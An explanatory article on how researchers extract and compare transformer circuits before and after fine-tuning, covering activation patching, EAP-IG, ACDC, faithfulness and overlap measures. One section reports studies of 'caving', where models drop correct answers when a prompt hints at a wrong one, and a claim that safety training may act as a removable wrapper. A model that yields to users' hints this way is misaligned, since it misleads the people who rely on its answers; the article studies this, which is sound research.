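# Measuring how much fine-tuning changes a neural network's circuits

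## Circuits and the question of what fine-tuning changes

Fine-tuning is further training of a neural network that has already learned from a large general dataset. Developers use it to turn a base model, which only continues text, into an assistant, to improve a model at arithmetic, or to make its output less biased. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out the computations inside a trained network. They commonly look for circuits, small parts of the network that each account for most of the model's behaviour on one narrow task. To study how fine-tuning changes a model, they extract circuits for the same task from the base model and the fine-tuned model, then report how much the two share. *Localized, unstable, and entangled* (2026), a study of bias against outsiders in several language models, reports overlaps from 2% to 98%, depending on the model, the kind of bias and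 the training data.

### A transformer as a graph

The models in this literature are transformers, the architecture behind most current language models. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long vector of numbers, called the residual stream, for each one. The stream's value at any layer is the token's original encoding plus everything that earlier layers have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel because it does no processing of its own.

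Attention heads and MLP (multilayer perceptron) blocks do the processing. An attention head moves information from one token's position to another's. An MLP block is a small feed-forward network that transforms the vector at each position separately. A component "reads" from the stream by applying a linear projection to it, and "writes" to the stream by adding its output back in. After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final token into logits, one score for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means that the token is more likely to come next.

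Because everything in the stream is a sum, researchers can draw the model as a graph. The heads in a layer work in parallel and add their outputs separately, so each head can be its own node. The MLP blocks, the input and the logits are also nodes. The input to any component splits into one term for each earlier component, and each term is an edge. For example, the edge from head A to head B is the part of B's input that comes from A. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) defines the graph this way and counts 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, the model that circuit researchers have studied most.

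That count follows from the architecture of GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP block. A head has three separate inputs: the query and the key, which together determine where it attends, and the value, which determines what it moves. Each of these inputs has an edge from every node in earlier layers. In total, there are 31,320 edges into heads, 1,014 into MLP blocks and 157 into the logits.

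The architecture fixes all these edges, so training cannot add an edge to the full graph or delete one. When researchers report a "new" edge, they mean that an existing connection now affects the output enough for their method to select it.

### Finding the circuit behind one prompt

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small performs indirect object identification, such as completing "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". A simple procedure for this task is to list the names, drop the one that occurs twice and output the one that is left. The paper traced the behaviour to 26 attention heads in seven classes, three of which correspond roughly to the steps of that procedure. Duplicate token heads, active at the second "John", mark that the name has occurred before. S-inhibition heads carry this signal to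 the end of the prompt, where it makes the name mover heads attend less to "John". The name mover heads then copy "Mary" to the output.

A circuit here is a subgraph that reproduces much of the model's behaviour on one task. The word refers to what an extraction method returns, which may not fully describe the mechanism. Most methods use activation patching, which works as follows for the Mary prompt.

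1. Choose a corrupted version of the clean prompt that removes the reason for the answer. Hanna and colleagues replace the second "John" with a third name, as in "Sally gave a drink to", which leaves "Mary" and "John" about equally likely.
2. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and save its activations.
3. Run the model on the clean prompt, but overwrite the output of one head with the saved value.
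4. Record how far the logit difference falls, that is, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".

A large fall means that the head carried information about which name occurs twice. The test misses components that handle something common to both prompts, such as the fact that a name should come next, because their activations hardly differ between the two runs. The choice of corrupted prompt therefore determines which part of the task the circuit covers. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists several corruptions of the same sentence, each of which traces a different property. For instance, changing all the names is suited to finding every relevant component, while exchanging the roles of the two people traces where the model represents the indirect object.

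Patching also works in the opposite direction, with clean activations pasted into the corrupted run. This finds components sufficient to restore the answer, whereas the procedure above finds components necessary for it. The two methods can give different results. If either of two heads can supply "Mary", removing only one has no effect, so the procedure above misses both. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the name mover heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads, which they called backup name movers, took over.

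To patch an edge, researchers change only what one component receives from another, while all other components that use the same output still receive the original. Patching all 32,491 edges one at a time is slow, and larger models have far more edges. Many studies therefore use gradients to estimate each edge's effect, called its attribution score, and keep the edges with the highest scores.

They then have to check that the selected edges do the job by themselves. In the test that Hanna and colleagues use, the model runs on the Mary prompt, but every edge outside the circuit carries its activation from the Sally prompt. Faithfulness is the share of the model's performance that survives:

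faithfulness = (m − b′) / (b − b′)

Here b is the full model's score on clean prompts, b′ is its score on corrupted prompts, and m is the circuit's score. A value of 1 means the circuit matches the full model, and 0 means it does no better than a model that saw only the corrupted prompt. Wang and colleagues used a slightly different measure. They compared the circuit directly with the full model, replacing the activations of heads outside the circuit with their averages. The full model had a mean logit difference of 3.56 and the circuit's was 0.46 lower, so the circuit reached 87% of the full model's score.

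Such percentages depend heavily on how the circuit is tested. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) varied seemingly minor details, such as whether the experimenter replaces nodes or edges and what values go in their place, and found that the scores often changed a lot. Wang and colleagues tested the indirect-object circuit by its nodes, even though they had specified it by its edges.

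### What the kinds of fine-tuning do to the weights

Fine-tuning changes the weights, the numbers inside the projections that components use to read and write. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce example answers. Preference optimisation, most often direct preference optimisation (DPO), makes a preferred answer more probable relative to a rejected one. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, and training makes the ones that earn a high reward more probable. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) restricts the update and can be combined with any of these methods. It freezes the original weight matrices and learns a correction to each one as the product of two thin matrices, so the correction can act along only a few directions.

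Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared public checkpoints from before and after each kind of training. They counted a weight as unchanged if it moved by no more than 0.00001. Supervised fine-tuning left 6% to 15% of the weights unchanged, while reinforcement learning and preference methods, which they group together, left 68.5% to 96% unchanged. The changes in this second group were spread at similar rates across nearly every weight matrix, and the updates had almost full rank, unlike LoRA's. So reinforcement learning can change an attention head's weights even when it leaves most of the model's weights unchanged.

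### Strengthened or rebuilt

Counting changed weights doesn't show how the network's mechanisms changed. The early studies mostly found that existing mechanisms remained after fine-tuning. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) concluded that fine-tuning usually learns a thin "wrapper" over existing capabilities. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Shaham and colleagues, 2024) concluded that largely the same circuit tracks entities before and after fine-tuning. Later, *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reported that on mathematical tasks the nodes mostly stayed the same, while the edges changed substantially and new circuits formed.

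The choice of task may explain part of this. GPT-2 already gets about 98% of indirect-object prompts right, so fine-tuning can improve little there, whereas the 2025 study used tasks chosen because the base models did badly on them. The two sides also measured different things. One looked at what the model computes and the other at which connections rank highest, so a capability can survive fine-tuning even when the highest-ranked edges change.

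Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026), in *Rewired or Gated?*, framed the dispute as whether training rewires a circuit, so that a largely new set of heads becomes critical, or gates it, so that the same heads carry the behaviour at different strengths. They compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions in three model families, using prompts that contradict a fact the model has stored, and concluded that training gates the circuit. Even so, the edges overlapped less than the heads in every family, which is the direction the 2025 result would suggest.

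### Three questions behind one figure

An overlap figure measures only how much the extracted subgraph changed. It doesn't measure how much the weights or the computation changed, so a low overlap alone doesn't show that training built something new.

Changes in a model's weights are weak evidence of changes in its circuits or behavior. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, studied caving, where a model gives up a correct answer because the prompt hints at a wrong one ("I think the answer is B"). They found that a few attention heads produced most of it. Copying the base model's query and output weights for those heads into the post-trained model barely changed how often it caved, so those weights don't explain why the two models behaved differently. The amount of training is also weak evidence. After training on about 200 generic assistant examples, none of which contained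 a hint, a base model caved in chat format at least as often as a model tuned on 939,000 examples.

The extracted subgraph can also change when the computation does not. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) is an especially clean example because it involves no fine-tuning. The study extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five Pythia models, using tokens that are common or rare in ordinary text. The circuits for common and rare tokens had different structures, but edges specific to one frequency band also worked broadly on the others, and a core shared by most bands was enough for nearly all of the performance. The proposed explanation is that the extraction method selects among edges that work about equally well, so small differences in the input can change which edges it selects. If someone had fine-tuned the model between two such extractions, the difference in structure would have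 looked like an effect of training.

*Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) examines how an irrelevant number pulls a model's estimate toward it. Base and instruction-tuned models shared about 0.64 to 0.66 of their top edges, while the circuits for low and high numbers within one model shared 0.66 to 0.71. Changing the model therefore reduced overlap only slightly more than changing the prompts did.

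Fine-tuning can also change a model's behaviour while leaving the list of important edges the same. Suppose that it flipped the sign of the signal that the S-inhibition heads send in the Mary example. The name mover heads would now attend more to "John" and copy that name. The same heads and edges would still matter, so a method that ranks edges by the absolute size of their effect could return an identical circuit for a model that gives the opposite answer. *Localized, unstable, and entangled* reports a milder case, in which a debiasing fine-tune reduced GPT-2 small's biased behaviour while 98% of the top 300 edges stayed the same. A list of edges shows which connections matter but not what passes along them, so we can't use it to distinguish a weaker version of the old computation from a different one.

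### What depends on the answer

The most practical question is whether work on a base model remains valid for the tuned model that people use. Pandere and colleagues argue that if tuning only gates a circuit, then probes, pruning and head-level steering developed on the base model should transfer to its instruction-tuned version without finding the heads again. If tuning rebuilds the circuit, every new checkpoint needs its own analysis. Their inference seems a little hasty, because a steering method that amplifies a head relies on what the head writes as well as on its importance. Finding the same head near the top of both models' rankings shows only that it is important in both.

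Jain and colleagues warn that if safety training only covers an unwanted capability with a wrapper, later fine-tuning on an unrelated task may remove the wrapper and expose the capability again.

The answer also affects where developers look for the cause of a fault. Gupta and colleagues found that the heads responsible for caving are already present in pretrained models, most of which cave in plain text before any assistant training. Alignment training, which can reward agreement with the user, is commonly blamed for caving, and the final reinforcement-learning stage did strengthen the effect of hints in 12 of their 13 comparisons. A developer who wants less caving could intervene on the heads or on that stage, but an overlap figure would not show that the stage mattered.

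## Extracting two circuits that can be compared

If the extractions from the base model and the fine-tuned model differ in anything besides the weights, some of the difference between the circuits may come from the procedure. So before extracting either circuit, researchers have to choose the definition of an edge, the prompts, the corruption, the output metric, the extraction method and the rule for circuit size, and then use the same choices for both models.

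### Edges and corrupted prompts

Pythia-160m has the same number of layers and heads as GPT-2 small, but *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* counts only 11,467 edges in it, about a third as many as in GPT-2 small. Most of the gap arises because the Pythia study gave each head a single input, whereas Hanna and colleagues separated the query, key and value. The rest comes from Pythia's design, in which a layer's heads and MLP block run in parallel and so have no edges between them. A 1,000-edge circuit therefore contains 3% of GPT-2 small's edges but 9% of Pythia-160m's. A base model and its fine-tuned version share an architecture, so differences in edge count are a problem mainly when someone loads the two with different settings or compares figures across studies.

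The choice of corrupted prompt matters more. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Kong, Lee and Jo, 2026) compared two 7-billion-parameter models with versions that further training had turned into masked diffusion models, which fill in blanked-out tokens over several steps instead of writing from left to right. Both models' prompts were given the same change of meaning, and the blanks stayed in the same places in the clean and corrupted versions so that they were not part of the corruption. The paper also tried a harder corruption on the indirect-object task, using the other name in the sentence. With this corruption, the overlap among the top 1,000 edges was 0.390, at least double the figure for either pair of models under the main corruption. Both models therefore need the same corruption, but the result may still hold only for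 that corruption.

### EAP-IG: scoring every edge

Hanna and colleagues introduced edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), one of the gradient methods for computing attribution scores. It builds on a simpler method, edge attribution patching (EAP). Take an edge from component u to component v, and let z_u be u's output on the clean prompt and z′_u its output on the corrupted prompt. EAP multiplies the change in u's output by the slope of the loss with respect to v's input, measured on the clean prompt:

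EAP score = (z′_u − z_u) · ∂L/∂z_v

The loss L is the negated task metric, for example the negative logit difference. A positive score means that corrupting the edge should make the model worse at the task. One backward pass gives the slopes for every component, so EAP needs only two forward passes and one backward pass per pair of prompts, however many edges the model has.

The weakness is that EAP measures the slope at a single point. When the model is almost certain of its answer, a loss based on probabilities is nearly flat there, so an edge can score close to zero even though corrupting it would change the answer. EAP-IG averages the slope over several inputs that lie between the corrupted prompt and the clean one:

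EAP-IG score = (z′_u − z_u) · (1/m) Σ ∂L(z′ + (k/m)(z − z′)) / ∂z_v, summed over k = 1, …, m

Here z and z′ without a subscript are the token embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts, the vectors the model first converts the text into. The procedure is as follows.

1. Run the model on both prompts and save every component's output.
2. Blend the two sets of embeddings. With m = 5, the value that Hanna and colleagues chose, the inputs are 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the way from corrupted to clean.
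3. Run the model on each blend, compute the slope of the loss at every component's input, and average the slopes over the blends.
4. For each edge, multiply the average slope by the change in u's output, then average over all the prompt pairs.
5. Rank the edges by the absolute value of their scores and select the circuit from that ranking.

EAP-IG has to blend the embeddings because no text lies halfway between "John" and "Sally". Blending also lets EAP-IG use a loss that compares the patched model's whole output distribution with the original model's. On the clean prompt the two distributions are identical, so the loss has zero gradient and EAP would score every edge as zero.

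Ranking edges by absolute value keeps those that push the model away from the correct answer. Ranking by signed value would give a circuit that performs better, as Hanna and colleagues point out, but it would drop components that matter because they suppress the correct answer.

One way to select the edges is to keep the top n. Hanna and colleagues instead used a greedy search, because it produced more faithful circuits at the same size. They then repeatedly deleted any component that had no incoming or no outgoing edges left. A component with no incoming edges receives only corrupted input, so keeping its outgoing edges achieves nothing. A budget of 1,000 edges can therefore produce a circuit with fewer than 1,000 edges, and the number may differ between the base and fine-tuned models even with the same budget.

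### ACDC: removing edges one at a time

ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery) starts with the whole graph and tests actual removals instead of estimating their effects. It measures the damage with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* used it in this way:

1. Start with a circuit C that contains every edge.
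2. Choose an edge e and replace what it carries with the value from the corrupted prompt. Edges removed earlier stay corrupted.
3. Compare the model's next-token probabilities with those of the full model on the clean prompt.
4. Remove e permanently if the divergence has risen by less than a threshold τ. Otherwise, restore it.
5. Repeat with the remaining edges.

In symbols, ACDC removes e if

KL(p_full ‖ p_C without e) − KL(p_full ‖ p_C) < τ

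The threshold τ presumably limits the increase in divergence from each removal, so many small increases can add up to a circuit whose output is noticeably different from the model's. The paper prints this criterion without the second term, which would make τ a limit on the total divergence, but its finished circuits have divergences of 0.24 to 0.50, far above its thresholds, which are below 0.002.

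The search is greedy, meaning it never reconsiders a removal. If two edges are interchangeable, ACDC can remove whichever it tests first and then has to keep the other.

No theory gives the right value of the threshold τ. The study tried 11 values between 0.01 and 0.000001 and discarded any for which another value gave both a smaller circuit and a lower divergence. A person then picked one value per model from those that met limits on accuracy, divergence and size. The choice greatly affects circuit size. In Pythia-410m, three neighbouring thresholds gave circuits of 5,949, 3,444 and 2,073 edges. To avoid favouring any condition, the study chose the threshold on a mixed set of prompts and applied it to every set it compared.

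Someone comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version could do the same, but one threshold can give circuits of different sizes, which can never overlap completely. Fixing the number of edges makes the sizes equal, but one circuit may then reproduce its model well and the other badly. It seems best to report the overlap both at equal size and at equal faithfulness. If the two figures differ, the conclusion depends on where the researcher cut the graph.

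The choice of method often depends on computing time. A single ACDC run took from about 80 seconds for Pythia-70m to 3.5 hours for Pythia-1b. Kong and colleagues needed less than 10 GPU-hours per 7-billion-parameter model for all their EAP-IG extraction and analysis.

### How much the method matters

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* ran both methods on the same models and copying task, keeping as many top-ranked EAP-IG edges as ACDC had kept. In the four Pythia models with at least 160 million parameters, the EAP-IG circuits recovered 2% to 15% of the full model's accuracy. The paper reports 79% to 99% for ACDC, with averages for these four models between 90% and 98%.

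| Model | ACDC accuracy | EAP-IG accuracy, same size | EAP-IG accuracy, larger circuit | Jaccard similarity at same size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160m | 0.92 | 0.15 | 0.49 (2× the edges) | 0.42 |
| Pythia-410m | 0.96 | 0.09 | 0.58 (3×) | 0.32 |
| Pythia-1b | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.58 (3×) | 0.36 |
| Pythia-1.4b | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.60 (5×) | 0.28 |

This is surprising because the same paper notes that the version of EAP-IG described above performed best on average on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB). Several things could explain the difference.

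The paper's explanation is that the top-ranked edges may not connect to one another. EAP-IG scores each edge separately, so it can select an edge out of a component without selecting any edge into it. Hanna and colleagues found that greedy search beats simple ranking, which supports this explanation. The Pythia comparison used simple ranking, so it tested EAP-IG's scores together with a selection rule known to be worse.

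The circuit sizes also favoured ACDC, because the study chose them by looking for thresholds at which ACDC did well. EAP-IG recovered at least half of the full model's accuracy once it had two to five times as many edges. It could rank highly on a benchmark that uses larger circuits or averages over several tasks, despite its poor result here.

Redundancy may add to the problem. A method that scores edges separately can rank two interchangeable edges so low that it drops both, whereas ACDC has to keep one. Accuracy is also a demanding measure, because the correct token must outscore every other token in the vocabulary. A circuit can preserve the logit difference between two candidate answers and still score some other token above the correct one.

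The study didn't distinguish between these explanations. Rerunning the comparison with greedy selection would be a simple first step. Until someone does that, the result is better evidence against small top-n circuits than against EAP-IG's scores.

In the last column of the table, circuits extracted from the same model by different methods have a Jaccard similarity of only 0.28 to 0.42. Comparing a base circuit from one method with a fine-tuned circuit from another is therefore not a reliable way to measure the effect of fine-tuning.

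The EAP-IG result also shows that a list of high-scoring edges may not reproduce the behaviour, as a circuit should. Kong and colleagues kept the top 1,000 edges in every model and describe them as a summary of where attribution is highest, not as a complete circuit. LLaMA-2-7B, one of their models, has about 1.6 million edges if they are counted in the same way as for GPT-2 small, so 1,000 edges are about 0.06% of the graph. Hanna and colleagues aimed for circuits of 1% to 2%. Overlap between two such lists can show whether the models share their most important connections, but not whether they have the same circuit.

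### Prompts that both models solve

If the base model fails on a prompt and the fine-tuned model succeeds, the two extracted circuits describe different behaviours. To avoid this, Kong and colleagues ran both models in each pair on the full set of prompts for each task, then extracted the circuits using 500 of the prompts that both models answered correctly.

On the indirect-object task, both models solved about 85% of the prompts (86.1% in one pair and 84.9% in the other), so the restriction removed few prompts. On Countdown, a puzzle that requires combining given numbers into an expression that equals a target, both models solved only about 20%.

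The Countdown extraction used only puzzles that both models in a pair solved. Qwen2.5-7B, the original model in one pair, solved 23.6% of the 2,500 puzzles, and Dream-7B, the diffusion model trained from it, solved 47.7%. Both models solved 507 of the puzzles, which is about 86% of Qwen's successes but only about 43% of Dream's. The comparison therefore excluded nearly 700 puzzles that Dream could solve after further training and Qwen could not. If that training built a new mechanism for harder puzzles, it would be easiest to find on the excluded ones.

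Restricting the comparison to prompts that both models answer correctly probably raises the overlap, because those prompts tend to be easy. Kong and colleagues still found an overlap close to zero on Countdown, so the choice of prompts is unlikely to explain it. A high overlap would be harder to interpret, since the fine-tuned model could still use a separate mechanism for the prompts that the base model gets wrong. Kong and colleagues say that their results describe successful computation on the shared prompts and should not be extended to failures or to the task as a whole.

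To recover some of the missing information, one could extract the fine-tuned model's circuit twice, once on the items both models solve and once on the items only the fine-tuned model solves. If the two circuits are about as similar as repeated extractions usually are, the fine-tuned model probably doesn't use different edges to solve the new items.

Two models may both answer an item correctly without being equally good at it, since one may be nearly certain while the other barely prefers the correct answer or has guessed well. A study of fine-tuning could help address this by requiring both models to favor correct answers over incorrect ones by a minimum margin in probability. On a task of naming a word's category, Hanna and colleagues dropped every prompt on which GPT-2 small's margin was less than 0.1, which left 198 prompts.

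### When the base model cannot do the task

Fine-tuning is often meant to teach something the base model does badly, in which case there may be few examples that both models get right. The extraction method will still return a circuit for the base model, because faithfulness compares a circuit with the model it came from, not with the correct answers.

Suppose, for example, that the fine-tuned model has an average logit difference of 3.0 on clean prompts and 0 on corrupted ones. A circuit that scores 2.4 then has a faithfulness of 0.8. If the base model scores 0.1 on clean prompts and 0 on corrupted ones, a circuit that scores 0.08 also has a faithfulness of 0.8, although neither the base model nor its circuit can do the task. An error of 0.05 in the circuit's score would also change faithfulness by 0.5 for the base model, but by less than 0.02 for the fine-tuned model.

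ACDC has a related problem, since it keeps the edges needed to reproduce the model's own output distribution. If the base model responds to every indirect-object prompt by repeating the most recent name, ACDC will find the edges responsible for that repetition. The resulting circuit may be valid, but for a different behaviour than identifying the indirect object. A low overlap with the fine-tuned model's circuit would then show only that the two models respond differently to the prompt, which was already clear from their accuracies.

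Pythia-70m had low competence at the copying task in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. Its accuracy was between 30% and 67%, depending on how common the words were, whereas the larger models reached at least 92.9%. ACDC kept about 31% of Pythia-70m's edges, compared with 3% to 12% in the larger models, yet its circuits recovered a smaller share of the model's accuracy than the larger models' circuits did. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* left Pythia-70m out of one of its main estimates because dividing by such a low accuracy made the result unstable.

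This affects how we should read studies that choose tasks on which the base model does poorly, as Wang, Hu and colleagues did with mathematics. Some of the change in edges they report may come from comparing a model that does the task with one that mostly doesn't. The same difficulty arises in reverse when fine-tuning removes a behaviour, as debiasing is meant to do, because the fine-tuned model's score then approaches zero and its circuit becomes hard to define.

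If the base model really can't do the task, it has no circuit for that task for fine-tuning to preserve. Fine-tuning may still have built the new ability from existing parts, but researchers need to intervene on the models to find out, because the base model's highest-ranked edges on prompts it fails don't identify those parts.

### Plain text or chat format

A base model can also seem incapable because of the prompt's format. Assistants are trained with a chat template, which surrounds the text with markers that show who is speaking. A base model's training data may contain few such markers or none, so the model can fail to use an ability it has when the prompt is in this format.

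Gupta and colleagues found that this can reverse a conclusion about alignment. They tested whether six base models and their aligned versions abandoned correct answers when given misleading hints. In chat format, four of the six base models answered only 11% to 16% of questions correctly even without a hint, so they had few correct answers to abandon. For Llama-3.1-8B, the chat-format comparison covered only 40 questions that both versions had answered correctly. The base model caved on none of them and the aligned model on 48%, which makes it look as though alignment created the problem. In plain text, there were 173 such questions, and the base model caved on 75% of them and the aligned model on 58%.

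Alignment seemed to increase caving in four of the six models when both versions used chat format. In plain text, the increase reversed or disappeared in three of those four. In the fourth, OLMo-2-7B, caving still rose from 33% to 43%. That rise was statistically significant when the researchers read answers from the logits, but not when they scored generated text.

These results concern behaviour, and Gupta and colleagues didn't extract edge circuits. But for four of the six base models, a circuit extracted in chat format would describe a model that mostly fails at the task. Giving each model its natural format (plain text for the base model, the chat template for the assistant) doesn't solve this, because the clean prompts would then differ and the overlap between the circuits would reflect the template as well as the training.

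The safest default is to give both models identical plain text, even though most people use the fine-tuned model in chat format, where its circuit may be different. Researchers can test for this by extracting the fine-tuned model's circuit in both formats. If those two circuits differ as much as the base and fine-tuned circuits do, format alone can produce a difference of that size. Small discrepancies between chat templates are also worth checking. Gupta and colleagues report that the template for one OLMo-2-32B checkpoint adds a token at the start of the sequence, while the next checkpoint's template doesn't.

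Format also affects where a model gives its answer. Most circuit metrics use the logits at the last token of the prompt, which assumes the answer comes next. Gupta and colleagues found that the answer read from that position matched the generated answer on 94% to 100% of prompts for aligned models in chat format, and on 60% to 93% for base models in plain text. The base version of Gemma-2-2b often began its answer with a new line, so the logits there partly reflected formatting. A circuit extracted using those logits would include edges unrelated to the task.

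### Checklist

- Define nodes and edges the same way in both models, and load both with the same software settings and numerical precision.
- Use the same clean and corrupted prompts, token for token, and repeat the extraction with at least one other corruption.
- Report each model's accuracy on the full set of prompts, in the format used for the extraction.
- If the extraction uses only shared successes, report what share they make up of each model's correct answers.
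- Check that generated answers agree with the metric that reads the logits, especially for the base model.
- Use one extraction method with the same metric, number of examples and selection rule for both models.
- Report the size of each circuit after deleting disconnected components, and its faithfulness with only the selected edges intact.
- Calculate the overlap at equal size and again at equal faithfulness.
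- If the base model cannot do the task, don't describe its subgraph as a circuit for that task.

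## Choosing a similarity measure

A circuit can look mostly preserved after fine-tuning on one measure and mostly changed on another, because the measures capture slightly different things. An overlap figure therefore means little unless the reader knows which formula was used, how large the circuits were and whether the researchers counted edges or nodes.

### A small example

An invented example network has six nodes: an input, heads A and B in the first layer, heads C and D in the second, and an output. Each head has a single input, so the network has 13 edges. The table gives each edge's absolute attribution score before and after fine-tuning. Each model's circuit contains every edge that scores at least 10.

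| Edge | Base score | Fine-tuned score | Circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| C → output | 50 | 48 | both |
| input → A | 40 | 42 | both |
| A → C | 38 | 35 | both |
| input → B | 15 | 9 | base only |
| B → C | 14 | 8 | base only |
| B → D | 13 | 7 | base only |
| D → output | 12 | 6 | base only |
| A → output | 11 | 5 | base only |
| input → C | 4 | 14 | fine-tuned only |
| input → output | 5 | 4 | neither |
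| input → D | 3 | 3 | neither |
| A → D | 2 | 2 | neither |
| B → output | 1 | 1 | neither |

The path from the input through A and C to the output is about as strong after fine-tuning as before. Five weaker edges lost between 40% and 55% of their scores and fell below the cut-off, while one edge rose above it. The base circuit therefore has 8 edges, the fine-tuned circuit has 4, and they share 3.

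### The formulas

Four measures need only those counts. With b edges in the base circuit, t in the fine-tuned circuit and s in both:

Jaccard similarity = s / (b + t − s)

Dice coefficient = 2s / (b + t)

overlap coefficient = s / min(b, t)

retention = s / b

Jaccard and Dice give the same value whichever model comes first, as does the overlap coefficient, which always divides by the size of the smaller circuit. Retention depends on the order because it measures how much of the base circuit remains after fine-tuning. Dividing s by t instead gives the share of the fine-tuned circuit that was already in the base circuit, so 1 − s/t is the share that is new. This new share is the most relevant figure for a claim that training recruited new edges, although papers rarely report it as their main result.

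The shared count among the top k edges is the number of edges that rank among the k highest-scoring in both models. It does not account for the cut-off.

The other two measures use the scores themselves. Weighted Jaccard compares an edge's score x in the base model with its score y in the fine-tuned model, and sums over every edge that is in at least one circuit:

weighted Jaccard = Σ min(x, y) / Σ max(x, y)

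Rank correlation, usually Spearman's, puts all n edges of the graph in order of score and uses the difference d between each edge's two ranks:

rank correlation = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1))

It is 1 if the two orders are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Here are all the measures for the invented pair, from lowest to highest.

| Measure | Calculation | Value | Question it answers |
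|---|---|---|---|
| Jaccard similarity | 3 / 9 | 0.33 | Of the edges in either circuit, how many are in both? |
| Retention | 3 / 8 | 0.38 | How much of the base circuit survives? |
| Dice coefficient | 6 / 12 | 0.50 | How large is the shared part relative to the average circuit? |
| Overlap coefficient | 3 / 4 | 0.75 | How much of the smaller circuit lies inside the larger? |
| Shared among the top 4 | 3 of 4 | 0.75 | Do the models agree on their 4 strongest edges? |
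| Weighted Jaccard | 162 / 209 | 0.78 | How much of the attribution falls on the same edges? |
| Shared among the top 8 | 7 of 8 | 0.88 | Do the models agree on their 8 strongest edges? |
| Rank correlation | 1 − 252 / 2,184 | 0.88 | Does the order of all the edges stay the same? |

Someone could use the Jaccard similarity alone to say that two thirds of the edges changed, or the rank correlation alone to say that fine-tuning left the circuit almost intact.

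The cut-off causes much of the disagreement. Four of the five edges that left the circuit are still among the fine-tuned model's top eight, so they count as lost under a fixed threshold but as shared under a fixed number of edges. Weighted Jaccard falls between the two because it counts a weakened edge as partly shared, but only if the calculation uses the actual scores of edges just outside a circuit. Setting those scores to zero lowers weighted Jaccard from 0.78 to 0.59, so a paper needs to specify which version it used.

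### Converting a Jaccard figure into shared edges

If two circuits have the same number of edges, a Jaccard similarity of 0.33 means that half of the edges survived fine-tuning, though readers often take it to mean a third. The denominator counts every edge found in either circuit, so it counts each replacement twice, once for the old edge and once for the new one.

If both circuits have n edges, the Jaccard similarity J is s / (2n − s). Solving for the shared fraction gives:

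s / n = 2J / (1 + J)

For example, two sets of 1,000 edges with a Jaccard similarity of 0.193 share 0.386 / 1.193 = 0.324 of their edges, or about 324. The right-hand side of the formula is also the Dice coefficient, even when the circuits differ in size. If they are the same size, Dice, retention and the overlap coefficient are equal.

| Jaccard similarity | Shared fraction at equal size |
|---|---|
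| 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 0.10 | 0.18 |
| 0.20 | 0.33 |
| 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 0.80 | 0.89 |

The difference matters most when someone compares results across papers. One study could report a "similarity" of 0.5 and another 0.67 for pairs of circuits that share the same proportion of their edges.

Even with a single formula, the similarity score depends on how many edges the researchers keep. Wang, Hu and colleagues compared circuits for several arithmetic tasks at three values of k, which sets how many edges are kept. In one comparison, they took the circuit for two-step problems, such as (61 − 45) × 45, and compared it with a circuit that merged those for the two separate steps. The table gives the number of edges these two circuits share, with the equivalent Jaccard similarity in brackets.

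| Circuits compared | Top 100 | Top 500 | Top 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step problems and merged single steps | 69 (0.53) | 259 (0.35) | 470 (0.31) |
| Addition/subtraction and multiplication/division | 51 (0.34) | 187 (0.23) | 357 (0.22) |
| Addition/subtraction and number sequences | 42 (0.27) | 156 (0.18) | 286 (0.17) |

These comparisons are between tasks, so they don't measure the effect of fine-tuning. They do show that the overlap for the first pair could be reported as 69% or 47%, depending on k. Agreement probably falls as k grows because the strongest edges have well-separated scores, whereas many weaker edges have similar scores and change places easily. The order of the three comparisons is the same at every k, so it seems reasonable to compare overlaps at the same k, but not a top-100 figure from one paper with a top-1,000 figure from another.

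### When one circuit is smaller

Suppose the base circuit has 1,000 edges and the fine-tuned circuit has 500, all of them from the base circuit. The Jaccard similarity is 500 / 1,000 = 0.5, although fine-tuning added no edges. The similarity would also be 0.5 if fine-tuning had kept all 1,000 edges and added 1,000 more, which is a very different change.

| What fine-tuning did | Base edges | Fine-tuned edges | Shared | Jaccard | Retention | New share |
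|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the edges dropped out | 1,000 | 500 | 500 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1,000 new edges joined | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| A third of the edges were replaced | 1,000 | 1,000 | 667 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

Training removed edges from the circuit in the first case and added edges in the second. Jaccard treats removed and added edges the same way, so it can't distinguish the two cases, but retention and the new share can.

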